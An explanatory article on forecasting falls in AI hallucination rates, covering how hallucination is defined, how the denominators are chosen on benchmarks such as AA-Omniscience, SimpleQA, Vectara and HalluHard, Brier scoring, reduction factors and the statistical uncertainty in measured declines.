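# Forecasting whether AI hallucination rates will fall by a given factor before a deadline

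## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes state things that are false, or that have no basis in a document the user gave them, in the same fluent tone they use for facts. Researchers call such a statement a hallucination. They test a model on a fixed set of questions and report the percentage of failures as its hallucination rate. Forecasters estimate the probability that this rate will fall by some factor, such as five or ten, before a given date.

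A question of this kind, built on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a public test of factual knowledge, could read:

> By 31 December 2027, will Artificial Analysis list a language model that has a hallucination rate of 2.2% or lower on version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience and answers at least 45% of the questions correctly?

The question covers every language model on the list, whoever built it, that reaches 45% accuracy (the share of all questions answered correctly). This floor excludes models that avoid errors by declining to answer almost everything. The hallucination rate is the one that Artificial Analysis computes on this version of this test. The baseline, from which the fall is measured, is the 11% that the firm listed on 1 November 2026 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in its "High" setting. The reduction factor is the baseline rate divided by the later rate, here 11 / 2.2 = 5.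 The deadline is 31 December 2027. Artificial Analysis is also the resolution source, meaning that its published figure settles the question.

Changing any one of these parts can turn a hard question into an easy one. On the same day, Artificial Analysis listed 4% for another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, so a fivefold fall from the lowest rate on the list would mean reaching 0.8% rather than 2.2%. Some questions leave most of the parts open. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028?* specifies a deadline but no rate, baseline or source. Its creator will decide whether the problem is "fixed", so two people can agree on everything that will happen and still bet against each other. Manifold's *Before 2027, will OpenAI release a frontier model* is far more specific. It specifies the developer, the test, the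 required ratio of declined to wrong answers and a ban on internet access, and its creator will look first to OpenAI's own evaluations.

### What counts as a hallucination

OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes hallucinations as cases in which a model confidently generates an answer that isn't true. In the research paper behind the post, also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

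That is an error about the world. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, calls this a failure of factuality and distinguishes it from a failure of faithfulness, which is an error about a supplied document. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) has an example of each. In the factuality example, a model names Charles Lindbergh as the first man on the moon. In the faithfulness example, a model summarises an article on the approval of the first Ebola vaccine and writes that the US regulator rejected the vaccine.

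The same sentence can count as a hallucination under one of the two standards but not the other. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, imagine a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general knowledge might not, because it is true. Summarisation researchers have long also counted statements that the document does not support, even if they are correct.

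Their remedy is for every test to specify three things: what it treats as the truth (a document, a database, the real world), how much of that the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. An output then counts as a hallucination if at least one claim in it is false by that standard. Suppose a model is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, and it names Haruki Murakami and adds that he writes novels about alienation. The first claim is false, because Jon Fosse won, but the second is true. The whole answer counts as hallucinated even though only one of its two claims is false, so counting by answers and counting by claims give different rates.

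A working definition of hallucination that covers both standards is a statement that a model presents as fact and that is false or unsupported by the source it was given. "Presents as fact" matters because an answer qualified with "probably" makes a weaker claim than a flat assertion, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating the two as the same. They also ask what a claim like "reduces hallucinations by 40%" measures, and whether the gain would carry over to another setting. The same doubt applies to any forecast, since a fivefold fall on trivia questions answered without documents would not establish a fivefold fall in summaries of contracts.

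### Benchmarks, graders and abstentions

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a procedure for scoring the answers. The first version of AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Each question has one short correct answer. The test is closed-book, meaning the model has no search tool or documents and must answer from what it learned in training. The model is also instructed to answer only if it is confident.

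A grader, which can be a person or another model, then marks each answer. Jackson and colleagues use Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with human markers more closely than the three other models they tried. One of their questions asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The grader marks "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct because it lacks the decimal, and "28.0" as incorrect. It marks a reply such as "I'm not certain without checking a table" as not attempted. Such a reply is an abstention, in which the model declines to answer or says that it does not know.

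The hallucination rate on this benchmark is

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

The denominator is the number of questions the model did not get right, whereas other benchmarks divide by all questions or all claims. Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions and gets 600 right, 40 wrong and 20 partly right, and abstains on 340. Its hallucination rate is 40 / (40 + 20 + 340), or 10%. If it instead guesses on half of the questions it declined, and gets 20 right and 150 wrong, its accuracy rises from 60% to 62%, but its hallucination rate rises to 190 / 380, or 50%.

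Real models differ in the same way. In November 2025, Jackson and colleagues reported 39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate for OpenAI's GPT-5 at its high setting, against 16% accuracy and a 26% hallucination rate for Anthropic's small Claude 4.5 Haiku. Haiku's hallucination rate was lower because it more often declined to answer instead of giving a wrong answer.

This is why the opening question has an accuracy floor, which Gemini 4 Argon may not meet. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, essentially the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, so its accuracy must be at least 54%. Argon is not among the top three, and the third-place score is 46. A net score of 46 or less combined with a 4% hallucination rate implies an accuracy of about 48% at most. Argon's accuracy could therefore be above or below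 the 45% floor, and whoever writes the question should look it up before choosing a baseline.

### How a yes/no question works

A forecaster answers a yes/no question with a probability. A forecaster who says 20% expects the answer to be yes for about one in five of the many questions they give that probability. The resolution criteria are the written rules that decide the result. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares them to a legal contract, in that two careful readers should agree, before and after the event, on which outcomes count.

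Most questions resolve as yes or no. Metaculus resolves a question as "ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, for instance because the expected data source has disappeared. It annuls a question if the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question turned out to be false. Neither outcome counts towards anyone's score. If a source has only become obsolete, the administrators try to replace it with an equivalent, unless the question's terms rule this out.

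After the result comes the score. The usual measure is the Brier score, and the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* has the common form:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²,

with the outcome set to 1 for yes and 0 for no. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose a forecaster puts 20% on the question about the 2.2% threshold. If it ends as no, the score is (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. If it ends as yes, the score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. A person who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time. For comparison, Metaculus reports 0.107 for its own combined forecast on questions that resolved in 2021.

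The Brier score squares the error so that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* considers a simpler rule, under which a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred, and rejects it because it is not "proper", meaning that an honest forecast does not get the best expected score. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes an event has a 20% chance has an expected score of 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68 for reporting 20%, but 0.80 for reporting 0%. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the expected scores are 0.16 for the honest 20% and 0.20 for the false 0%. This penalty for exaggeration matters for an unlikely event such as a tenfold fall, where "no chance" is a tempting answer.

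Brier scores from different writers may not be comparable, because some use a version twice as large. Mr Honner's *The Brier Score* (2023) treats a 70% forecast of rain as two forecasts, 70% for rain and 30% for no rain, and adds both squared errors. On that scale the forecaster above gets 0.08 or 1.28.

### From percentages to factors and halving times

Companies tend to announce progress as a percentage fall, while forecasting questions often use a reduction factor. If a rate falls by a share r, the reduction factor is 1 / (1 − r). In *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), its 5 May launch post for ChatGPT's new default model, OpenAI claimed that the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance. That leaves 47.5% of the old number, so the reduction factor is 1 / 0.475, or about 2.1. On difficult conversations that users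 had flagged for factual errors, the same pair of models showed a 37.3% fall in inaccurate claims, a factor of about 1.6.

Both figures come from internal evaluations, and OpenAI gave no underlying rates. The first claim would fit a fall from 40% to 19% or from 4% to 1.9%. GPT-5.5 Instant also writes shorter answers, which alone would lower a plain count of false claims.

As the percentage reduction grows, the equivalent factor rises slowly at first, then very fast as the reduction approaches 100%. An 80% reduction is a factor of 5 and a 90% reduction is a factor of 10, so going from 80% to 90% means halving the remaining rate. Factors from successive periods multiply. If a rate halves in each of two years, it falls by a factor of 4, which is a 75% reduction, not the 100% you would get by adding the percentages.

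To judge whether a factor is plausible by a deadline, it helps to turn it into a pace. Suppose that a rate keeps falling at a constant proportional speed and halves every h months. After T months it has gone through T / h halvings, so it has fallen by a factor of k = 2^(T/h). Solving for h gives the halving time that a question requires:

h = T / log2(k).

| Fall in the rate | Share that remains | Reduction factor | Halving time needed if T = 12 months |
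|---|---|---|---|
| 37.3% | 62.7% | 1.6 | 17.8 months |
| 50% | 50% | 2 | 12 months |
| 52.5% | 47.5% | 2.1 | 11.2 months |
| 80% | 20% | 5 | 5.2 months |
| 90% | 10% | 10 | 3.6 months |
| 99% | 1% | 100 | 1.8 months |

The constant pace is a simplification. The lowest published rate changes only when someone tests a new model, so it falls in steps, and a deadline just before a major release can exclude a drop that a deadline a month later would include.

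A fall in percentage points is a third way to report the same change, and the easiest to misread. Claude 4.5 Haiku's 26% dates from November 2025. In April 2026 Artificial Analysis listed 17% for xAI's Grok 4.20 on the same version of the benchmark. The difference is 9 percentage points, and the factor is about 1.5. The fall in the opening question, from 11% to 2.2%, is 8.8 points, but the factor is 5. The same fall in points is a larger factor when the baseline is lower, but it looks the same size on a chart with an ordinary percentage axis.

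The 17% rate from April and the 4% rate from November 2026 come from different tests, so dividing one by the other doesn't show that the rate fell by a factor of more than 4. Between those dates, Artificial Analysis moved to version 1.1 and dropped questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models.

There are 14 months between 1 November 2026 and the end of 2027, so for a fivefold fall, from 11% to 2.2%, the rate must halve every 6.0 months. If Gemini 4 Argon meets the accuracy floor, the best qualifying model is already at 4%. The rate would then have to fall by a further factor of only 1.8, and halving about every 16 months would be enough.

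## Choosing which rate to count

The denominator for the 11% and 2.2% in the opening question is the number of questions that a model did not answer correctly. With another denominator, the same answers would give different percentages and would sometimes rank a different model first. A forecaster therefore has to choose the denominator before asking whether a fivefold fall is likely.

### Three denominators

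Call the number of correct answers c, partly correct answers p, incorrect answers i and abstentions a. The three common rates all have i on top and differ only in the total:

- share of all questions: i / (c + p + i + a)
- share of answers given: i / (c + p + i)
- share of questions not answered correctly: i / (p + i + a)

Jackson and colleagues count wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly, and "the AA-Omniscience rate" below always means that share. The imaginary model from earlier, with 600 correct answers, 40 wrong, 20 partly correct and 340 abstentions, has an AA-Omniscience rate of 10% (40 of 400). It is wrong on 4% of all questions and in 6.1% of the answers it gives.

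The benchmark's net score comes from the same counts:

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

It runs from −100 to 100, and the imaginary model gets 56.

Artificial Analysis publishes accuracy and the AA-Omniscience rate, and a reader can work out the other rates from those two. If A is accuracy and H is the AA-Omniscience rate, both as fractions, the share of all questions answered wrongly is H(1 − A). Ignoring partly correct answers, the share of given answers that are wrong is H(1 − A) / (A + H(1 − A)). When a model's accuracy is missing but its net score N (also as a fraction) is known, A = (N + H) / (1 + H). For Gemini 4 Carbon, with a net score of 54 and a rate of 11%, this gives an accuracy of about 59%.

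Journalists sometimes give the wrong denominator for a hallucination rate. A DeepLearning.AI article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then gives 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Those figures can't both be right under that definition, because a model that gets 54% of all questions right can be wrong on at most 46%. The 88% is the AA-Omniscience rate, which means the model was wrong on about 40% of all questions. If the accuracy and the reported rate add up to more than 100%, the rate's denominator isn't all questions.

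### Claude 4.5 Haiku against Claude Fable 5.1

The choice of rate greatly affects how two of Anthropic's models compare. In November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% accuracy and a 26% hallucination rate. On 16 September 2026, Jackson and colleagues' results page for the same version of the benchmark listed Claude Fable 5.1, at its maximum effort setting, with 67% accuracy, the highest of any model, and a net score of 43. Fable was therefore wrong on about 24% of all questions (67 − 43), which is 73% of the 33% it did not get right. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported the rate as 72.6% when the model came out.

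| Measure (version 1 of AA-Omniscience) | Claude 4.5 Haiku, November 2025 | Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, share of all questions | 22% | 24% | 0.9 |
| Wrong, share of answers given (partly correct answers ignored) | 58% | 26% | 2.2 |
| AA-Omniscience rate | 26% | 73% | 0.4 |
| Net score | −6 | 43 | none |

A forecaster who took Haiku as the baseline could correctly report that hallucination had barely changed, more than halved or nearly tripled, depending on the denominator. Fable attempted 93.4% of the questions, while Haiku attempted only about 40%. Someone who put the whole test to both models would get about the same number of false answers from each. An answer picked at random would be much less likely to be false if it came from Fable, but Haiku would be much less likely to give a false answer when asked about something it didn't know.

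Counting partly correct answers changes the comparison a little. Jackson and colleagues report that the lowest attempt rate among their 36 models was 42% and the next lowest was 65%. Haiku's right and wrong answers add up to 38%, so Haiku is almost certainly the model at 42%, with partly correct answers making up the other 4%. Including them lowers the wrong share of Haiku's answers from 58% to 52%. Partly correct answers may also explain why the launch post by Jackson and colleagues gives Haiku's rate as both 28% and 26%. The post describes the rate as incorrect answers divided by the total of incorrect answers and abstentions, which leaves out partly correct answers and would give Haiku about 27%.

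The comparison doesn't show a trend, because Haiku is a small model and Fable is far more capable. The grading may also have shifted slightly, because Artificial Analysis (2026) began checking answers with a newer grading model in August. Most models' scores on its overall index changed by less than a point, however.

Only the share of all questions measures every model on the same set. The share of answers given covers the questions a model chose to answer, and the AA-Omniscience rate covers those it didn't get right. The AA-Omniscience rate therefore covers 84% of the test for Haiku and 33% for Fable, probably the hardest part. Its denominator also shrinks as a model learns more. If a model keeps giving wrong answers to 20% of all questions while its accuracy rises from 50% to 75%, its AA-Omniscience rate doubles from 40% to 80%.

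When two models have the same accuracy, all three rates rank them in the same order. In November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 at its high setting both had 39% accuracy, but Grok 4's AA-Omniscience rate was 64% and GPT-5's was 81%. Grok 4 was wrong on 39% of all questions and GPT-5 on 49%. Of the answers each model gave, about 50% of Grok 4's were wrong and 56% of GPT-5's. Haiku's share of wrong answers was close to GPT-5's, at 58%, even though its AA-Omniscience rate was only a third of GPT-5's.

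Small differences in accuracy matter too. Fable 5.1 replaced Claude Fable 5, and Artificial Analysis reported that accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2% while the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Despite that nine-point jump, the share of all questions answered wrongly rose only from 22.0% to 23.8%. Right and wrong answers both increased by about 1.8 per 100 questions, so the net score stayed level.

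The same effect applies to the opening question. Gemini 4 Carbon's 11% rate, at about 59% accuracy, means it answers about 4.6% of all questions wrongly. Cutting the rate to 2.2% is a fivefold reduction, but the reduction in wrong answers across all questions depends on accuracy. At the minimum accuracy of 45%, a model with a 2.2% rate would answer 1.2% of all questions wrongly, a reduction by a factor of 3.8. At 80% accuracy, it would answer 0.44% wrongly, a reduction by a factor of about 10.

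### The model that came first by declining

On the results page of 16 September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest AA-Omniscience hallucination rate, at 1%. The next lowest was 12%. MiniCPM5-1B, made by the Chinese lab OpenBMB, has one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than leading models have.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) attributes this to the model declining the vast majority of the questions. Its net score is −1. With an AA-Omniscience rate of about 1%, it can have answered at most about 1.5% of all questions wrongly, and a net score of −1 then means it answered at most about 1% correctly. Because the net score is negative, the "most truthful" model on the list was wrong more often than right on the few questions it answered.

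A visitor to the model's page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, asked whether the result was a mistake and offered to advertise it in the model's description. OpenBMB replied that it was not necessarily a mistake, but that a small model can get such a result by often refusing to answer. It said people should read the figure together with the answer rate and accuracy, and that it had left the result out of the description for that reason.

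OpenBMB's next model, MiniCPM5-2B, is a less extreme example. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that it attempts 29% of the questions and gets 8% of all questions right. Its AA-Omniscience rate of 22% is far below Fable 5.1's 73%, yet about 70% of the answers it gives are wrong, compared with 26% for Fable.

Suppose someone had asked in November 2025 whether the lowest rate on the list would fall fivefold within a year from Haiku's 26%. The answer would have been yes, because MiniCPM5-1B lowered it by a factor of about 26. This would have been true even if no model's knowledge had improved.

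Declining to answer does have value. Other models of similar size guess on most questions and have net scores between −70 and −89, and Artificial Analysis calls abstaining the more honest behaviour. Jackson and colleagues add that a model which recognises the limits of its knowledge can pass a question on to a search tool. But most people who ask whether hallucination will fall are thinking of a model that also answers their questions, and a hallucination rate alone doesn't show whether a model does.

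### Accuracy floors and penalties

The simplest remedy is a minimum accuracy, like the 45% in the opening question. It excludes MiniCPM5-1B, but forecasters should know that it still lets a developer trade away any accuracy above the minimum. For example, a model might get 60% of the questions right and 30% wrong and decline 10%, which gives it an AA-Omniscience rate of 75%. Its developer then trains it to answer only when it is very sure, and it stops giving 28 of every 30 wrong answers and 12 of every 60 right ones. It now gets 48% right and 2% wrong and declines 50%, for a rate of 3.8%. The rate has fallen by a factor of almost 20 and the model still meets the minimum, but it has learned no new facts and withholds a fifth of the correct answers it used to give. Telling good answers from bad ones that well would be a real achievement, and some users would be glad of the trade.

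A 45% accuracy floor would also exclude a model with 44.9% accuracy and almost no errors, but include one with 45.1%. Any floor high enough to be difficult for a leading model to meet would exclude small models such as Haiku, which had 16% accuracy.

A penalty for wrong answers avoids the hard edge. Each correct answer earns 1 point, each abstention 0, and each wrong answer costs k points. If a model has a probability q of being right, answering earns q − k(1 − q) points on average, so answering beats declining only when

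q > k / (1 + k).

The net score sets k = 1, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, which is a lenient standard for medicine or law. The threshold rises to 75% with k = 3 and to 90% with k = 9.

The size of the penalty is a judgement about how bad a false answer is, and it can change the ranking. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that under their score, a model that refused every question would get 0 and come fourth out of 36. They suggest a future version could lower the penalty to half a point. A model that answers everything and is right half the time would then score 25 instead of 0, while one that refuses everything would still score 0. A heavier penalty would favour refusal. With k = 3, Fable 5.1's version 1 answers would score about −4, below the 0 for refusing everything.

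That last result is a slightly unfair measure of Fable because the test instructions state only that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly, not how much better. A model needs that difference specified to choose the right threshold for answering, so a penalty works best if the instructions include it.

A more basic problem with using the net score for a question about a reduction factor is that it can be zero or negative, so ratios between scores, such as Haiku's −6 and Fable's 43, have no meaning. The score also combines correct and false answers, so a model that answers 43% of the questions correctly and declines the rest would get the same 43 as Fable without giving any false answers.

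Artificial Analysis now combines the measures differently in its overall index of model ability. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience v1.1 counts for 10% of the index, and 1 minus the AA-Omniscience rate counts for 5%, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A model that declined every question would still get 5 of the 15 points. On the version 1.1 figures listed on 1 November 2026, Fable 5.1 would get about 8.4 points and Gemini 4 Carbon about 10.3, because Carbon's lower rate outweighs Fable's higher accuracy.

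None of these remedies helps if the grader doesn't mark a false statement "incorrect". In one example from the grader's instructions, the question is who devised a philosophical thought experiment, and the correct answer is Carl Ginet. The model replies that it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The grader has to mark this as not attempted. A model could therefore lower every hallucination rate by putting "I don't know, but it could have been" in front of its guesses, and its users would still read the wrong names. It would also lose credit for its correct guesses, so an accuracy floor gives some protection.

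### Counting answers or counting claims

AA-Omniscience questions require short answers with one fact in each, so a wrong answer is the same as a false claim. A longer answer can contain both true and false claims, so the hallucination rate depends on whether we count claims or responses. If a model's only response is a biography with 20 claims, one of them false, its hallucination rate is 5% per claim and 100% per response.

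Over many such biographies the two rates converge somewhat, but they still fall at different speeds. If each claim has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, the share of 20-claim responses with at least one false claim is

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%.

If the rate per claim falls fivefold to 1%, the rate per response falls to 18%, a factor of only 3.5. For the rate per response to fall fivefold, from 64% to 12.8%, the rate per claim would have to fall to about 0.7%, a factor of 7.3. A fivefold drop in hallucinations in long answers is therefore considerably harder to achieve when measured per response than per claim.

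The rate per response depends heavily on whether errors are independent, and they probably aren't. Models tend to make several errors about the same obscure person or event. Suppose that 100 biographies contain 2,000 claims, and that the 100 false claims are all in 10 biographies, 10 in each. The rate per claim is 5%, but the rate per response is 10% instead of the 64% it would be if errors were independent. If a new model makes only one error in each of those 10 biographies, the rate per claim falls by a factor of 10 but the rate per response doesn't change.

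Published rates for long answers can look reassuringly small for this reason. An OpenAI chart shows rates from 0.6% to 5.7% for GPT-5-era models with web browsing on LongFact and FActScore, two tests that check long answers claim by claim. If an answer made 20 independent claims, a rate of 0.6% per claim would mean at least one error in about 11% of answers, and 5.7% would mean at least one in 69%. The highest rate in OpenAI's corresponding chart for models without browsing is 37.7%, at which nearly every answer of that length would contain an error.

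A developer can lower either rate by changing the length of its answers. Adding 20 obviously true claims, such as that Paris is in France, would lower the biography's rate per claim from 5% to 2.5%. Shorter answers lower the rate per response. If 5% of claims are false, cutting answers from 20 claims to 10 reduces the share of answers with an error from 64% to 40%. Both the number of claims and the rate per claim also depend on how the grader divides sentences, because "the Norwegian novelist Jon Fosse won in 2023" could be one claim or three. A question about long answers should therefore specify the counting unit and the procedure for splitting text into claims, and ask for the average number of claims per answer at both dates.

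### Which rate suits which purpose

For someone who acts on a model's answers without checking them, the most useful rate is the share of its answers that are wrong, because that is the chance that any given answer will mislead them. This rate needs to be paired with a minimum attempt rate, or a model could score well by answering only the easiest questions. For a company that sends a model a fixed list of questions every day, the share of all questions answered wrongly is more useful, because multiplying it by the length of the list gives the number of wrong answers that staff have to catch each day.

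The AA-Omniscience rate suits a narrower question, whether developers are teaching their models to admit ignorance. The net score is better for choosing between models on a given day than for measuring a fall. For long texts, the choice of rate depends on how much harm a single error does. A lawyer who files a brief with one invented case is in trouble however good the rest is, so the rate per response fits. An editor who checks a draft line by line cares more about the number of corrections, which depends on the rate per claim.

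The opening question uses the AA-Omniscience rate mainly because Artificial Analysis publishes it. That is a reasonable choice, but the 45% accuracy floor would let a model reach 2.2% with accuracy about 14 points below Gemini 4 Carbon's. Raising the floor to 59% would prevent this, and a yes would then mean that the best qualifying model makes at most a fifth as many false statements as Carbon while answering at least as many questions correctly.

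## Choosing a benchmark that can show the fall

A hallucination rate depends on the benchmark used to measure it, often more than on the choice of model. OpenAI's GPT-5 makes false claims about 1% of the time on one test and fails about 65% of the time on another. Some benchmarks also couldn't show a fivefold or tenfold fall, because they contain too few questions or their graders make too many mistakes.

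### Four kinds of benchmark

Closed-book benchmarks with short answers are the easiest to grade. SimpleQA, which Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2024, has 4,326 questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. SimpleQA Verified, made by Google researchers, is a corrected subset of 1,000 questions. OpenAI also publishes models' results on PersonQA, a set of questions about people, but it doesn't publish the questions, so outsiders can't check the results.

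AA-Omniscience is the same kind of benchmark, except that an AI agent wrote the questions. Jackson and colleagues had the agent draft them from authoritative publications, then rewrite or discard the ambiguous ones. For instance, the agent narrowed a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law by specifying a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The researchers also tested the questions on models from many labs to keep the set difficult. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, half as many as the first version.

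Some of those questions are public, so a developer could train a model on them. When version 1.1 came out in October 2026, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models and found that their net scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones. That is good evidence against widespread cheating, though an average can't rule it out for any single model.

A second family of benchmarks tests whether a model sticks to a document. Vectara, which sells software for detecting hallucinations, gives each model 7,731 articles and asks for summaries that use only what the article contains. About half of the articles are complex texts such as technical manuals. Vectara's own detection model, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and summaries that score below 0.5 count as hallucinated. The hallucination rate covers only the articles a model agreed to summarise, so Vectara also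 publishes the share of articles each model summarised. Until late 2025 the leaderboard used only 1,000 articles. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports that their median length was about 217 words.

FACTS Grounding, from Google DeepMind, tests answers based on long documents. It combines the verdicts of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, because a single grader might favour its own answers. Tamber and colleagues point out that testing only fidelity to a document is inadequate, because a model that copied out the whole article would never hallucinate but its summary would be useless.

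*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests long answers over a three-turn conversation. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The model under test has to cite a source for its factual claims.

The grader, GPT-5-mini, extracts claims from the answers, searches for the cited sources and reads their full text, including PDFs. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist as cited or doesn't support the claim. In coding, where citations are rare, the grader reads the whole answer and flags it if the code installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues ran 100 conversations in each of the three text domains and checked five claims per answer, or at most 1,500 claims per domain.

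SAFE, an older grader that many researchers use for long answers, checks claims against only the snippets that a search engine returns, rather than the full page. It can therefore mark a true claim as unsupported when the evidence is in a table or footnote further down.

Artificial Analysis also runs a legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, in which a finished document gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. The score depends on several other legal criteria as well, so it can't be converted into a hallucination rate.

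Finally, developers run their own tests. OpenAI uses a model with web access to grade its models' responses to prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. Aigazine reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking made incorrect claims in 0.8% of cases on these prompts, and that 5.8% of its responses had at least one major error. Such prompts are probably the closest to what users experience, but nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the test, and OpenAI can change it. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, notes that Anthropic had made its test of questions with false premises harder, so the results aren't comparable with those in its earlier system cards (the reports it publishes with new models).

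### GPT-5 on six benchmarks

GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and has results on all of these families. The rates below come from Fan and colleagues, Aigazine, Vectara and Jackson and colleagues.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 setting | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | GPT-5 family, no web search | False claims in long answers | About 1% |
| OpenAI's user-like prompts | Thinking | False claims | 1.1% |
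| OpenAI's user-like prompts | Thinking | Responses with a major error | 7.3% |
| SimpleQA | Thinking, with web search | Questions not answered correctly | 4.9% |
| Vectara's leaderboard, 7,731 articles | Not specified | Summaries with a hallucination | Over 10% |
| HalluHard | Thinking, no web search | Claims that fail the source check (in coding, whole responses) | 64.8% |
| AA-Omniscience, version 1 | High | Wrong answers, among questions not answered correctly | 81% |

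The highest rate is more than 70 times the lowest. Part of the gap comes from different denominators. GPT-5's 81% on AA-Omniscience would be 49% if it were calculated over all questions. Subject matter explains more of the gap. According to Fan and colleagues, LongFact's topics are well documented online, while half of HalluHard's research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations.

HalluHard also has a stricter standard of proof. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model writes that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge and cites the right paper, but the claim fails because the paper requires answers that don't change. On the research questions, 28% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims failed because of the reference itself, but 74% failed because the reference didn't support the content. A true statement with the wrong citation would also fail, though it would probably pass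 on LongFact.

GPT-5.2's hallucination rate varies similarly across benchmarks. It is 0.8% on OpenAI's prompts but 53.8% on HalluHard in thinking mode without search. A blog post quoted by the fact-checking site Lenz puts the rate at roughly 8% to 12% on Vectara's leaderboard, although that figure is third-hand and reported without a model setting.

A model's reasoning setting can affect its hallucination rate as much as switching to a new model. On HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2 had a hallucination rate of 46.4% with reasoning switched off and 25.7% at high reasoning effort, which is lower by a factor of 1.8. A forecasting question that specifies only "GPT-5.2" as its baseline could therefore start from either rate.

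Model rankings also differ between benchmarks. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest AA-Omniscience rate in November 2025 because it declined to answer so often, but on HalluHard its 79.5% rate was the third highest of 17 model configurations. HalluHard's prompts call for detailed explanations, and models decline these far less often than short questions. When Vectara launched its larger set, the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%, while the much more capable Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6% and missed the top 25.

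A forecaster can't assume that a trend on one of these benchmarks will hold on another. If a developer trains its models to decline more often, the AA-Omniscience rate could fall fivefold while the Vectara rate stays the same, because a model given the article rarely needs to decline.

### How many errors it takes to measure a factor

Suppose a model hallucinates in 14 of 1,000 summaries and its successor in 7. The measured reduction factor is 2, but a different sample of 1,000 documents might have given 12 and 9. To see how uncertain the factor is, statisticians work with its natural logarithm. If p1 is the earlier rate, p2 the later one and n the number of items in each test, the standard error of the log ratio is

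SE = sqrt((1 − p1)/(n p1) + (1 − p2)/(n p2)).

With p1 = 0.014, p2 = 0.007 and n = 1,000, this gives an SE of sqrt(0.070 + 0.142) = 0.46. Dividing and multiplying the measured factor of 2 by e^(1.96 × SE), here about 2.5, gives a 95% interval of 0.8 to 5. The true rate might have fallen fivefold or risen slightly.

On Vectara's new set of 7,731 articles, the same two rates would mean about 108 and 54 errors, and the interval would shrink to between 1.4 and 2.8. When both rates are low, the interval's width depends on the number of errors rather than the number of items, because the standard error of the log of the ratio is close to sqrt(1/x1 + 1/x2), where x1 and x2 are the two error counts. The later, smaller count contributes most of the uncertainty.

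This makes large factors hard to measure from a low baseline. Measuring a fivefold fall to within a factor of 1.5 either way takes about 140 errors before the fall and 28 after. That requires a benchmark with 1,400 items if the baseline rate is 10%, or 14,000 if it is 1%, which is nearly twice as many as Vectara has.

Even a perfect score may not be enough to confirm the required fall. The formula does not work at zero errors, but a model that makes no errors in n items could still have a true error rate as high as about 3/n (the 95% limit). For 1,000 documents, that limit is 0.3%. A fall from 14 errors to none would therefore establish a factor of only about 4.7, so the set is too small to confirm a fivefold fall from that starting point.

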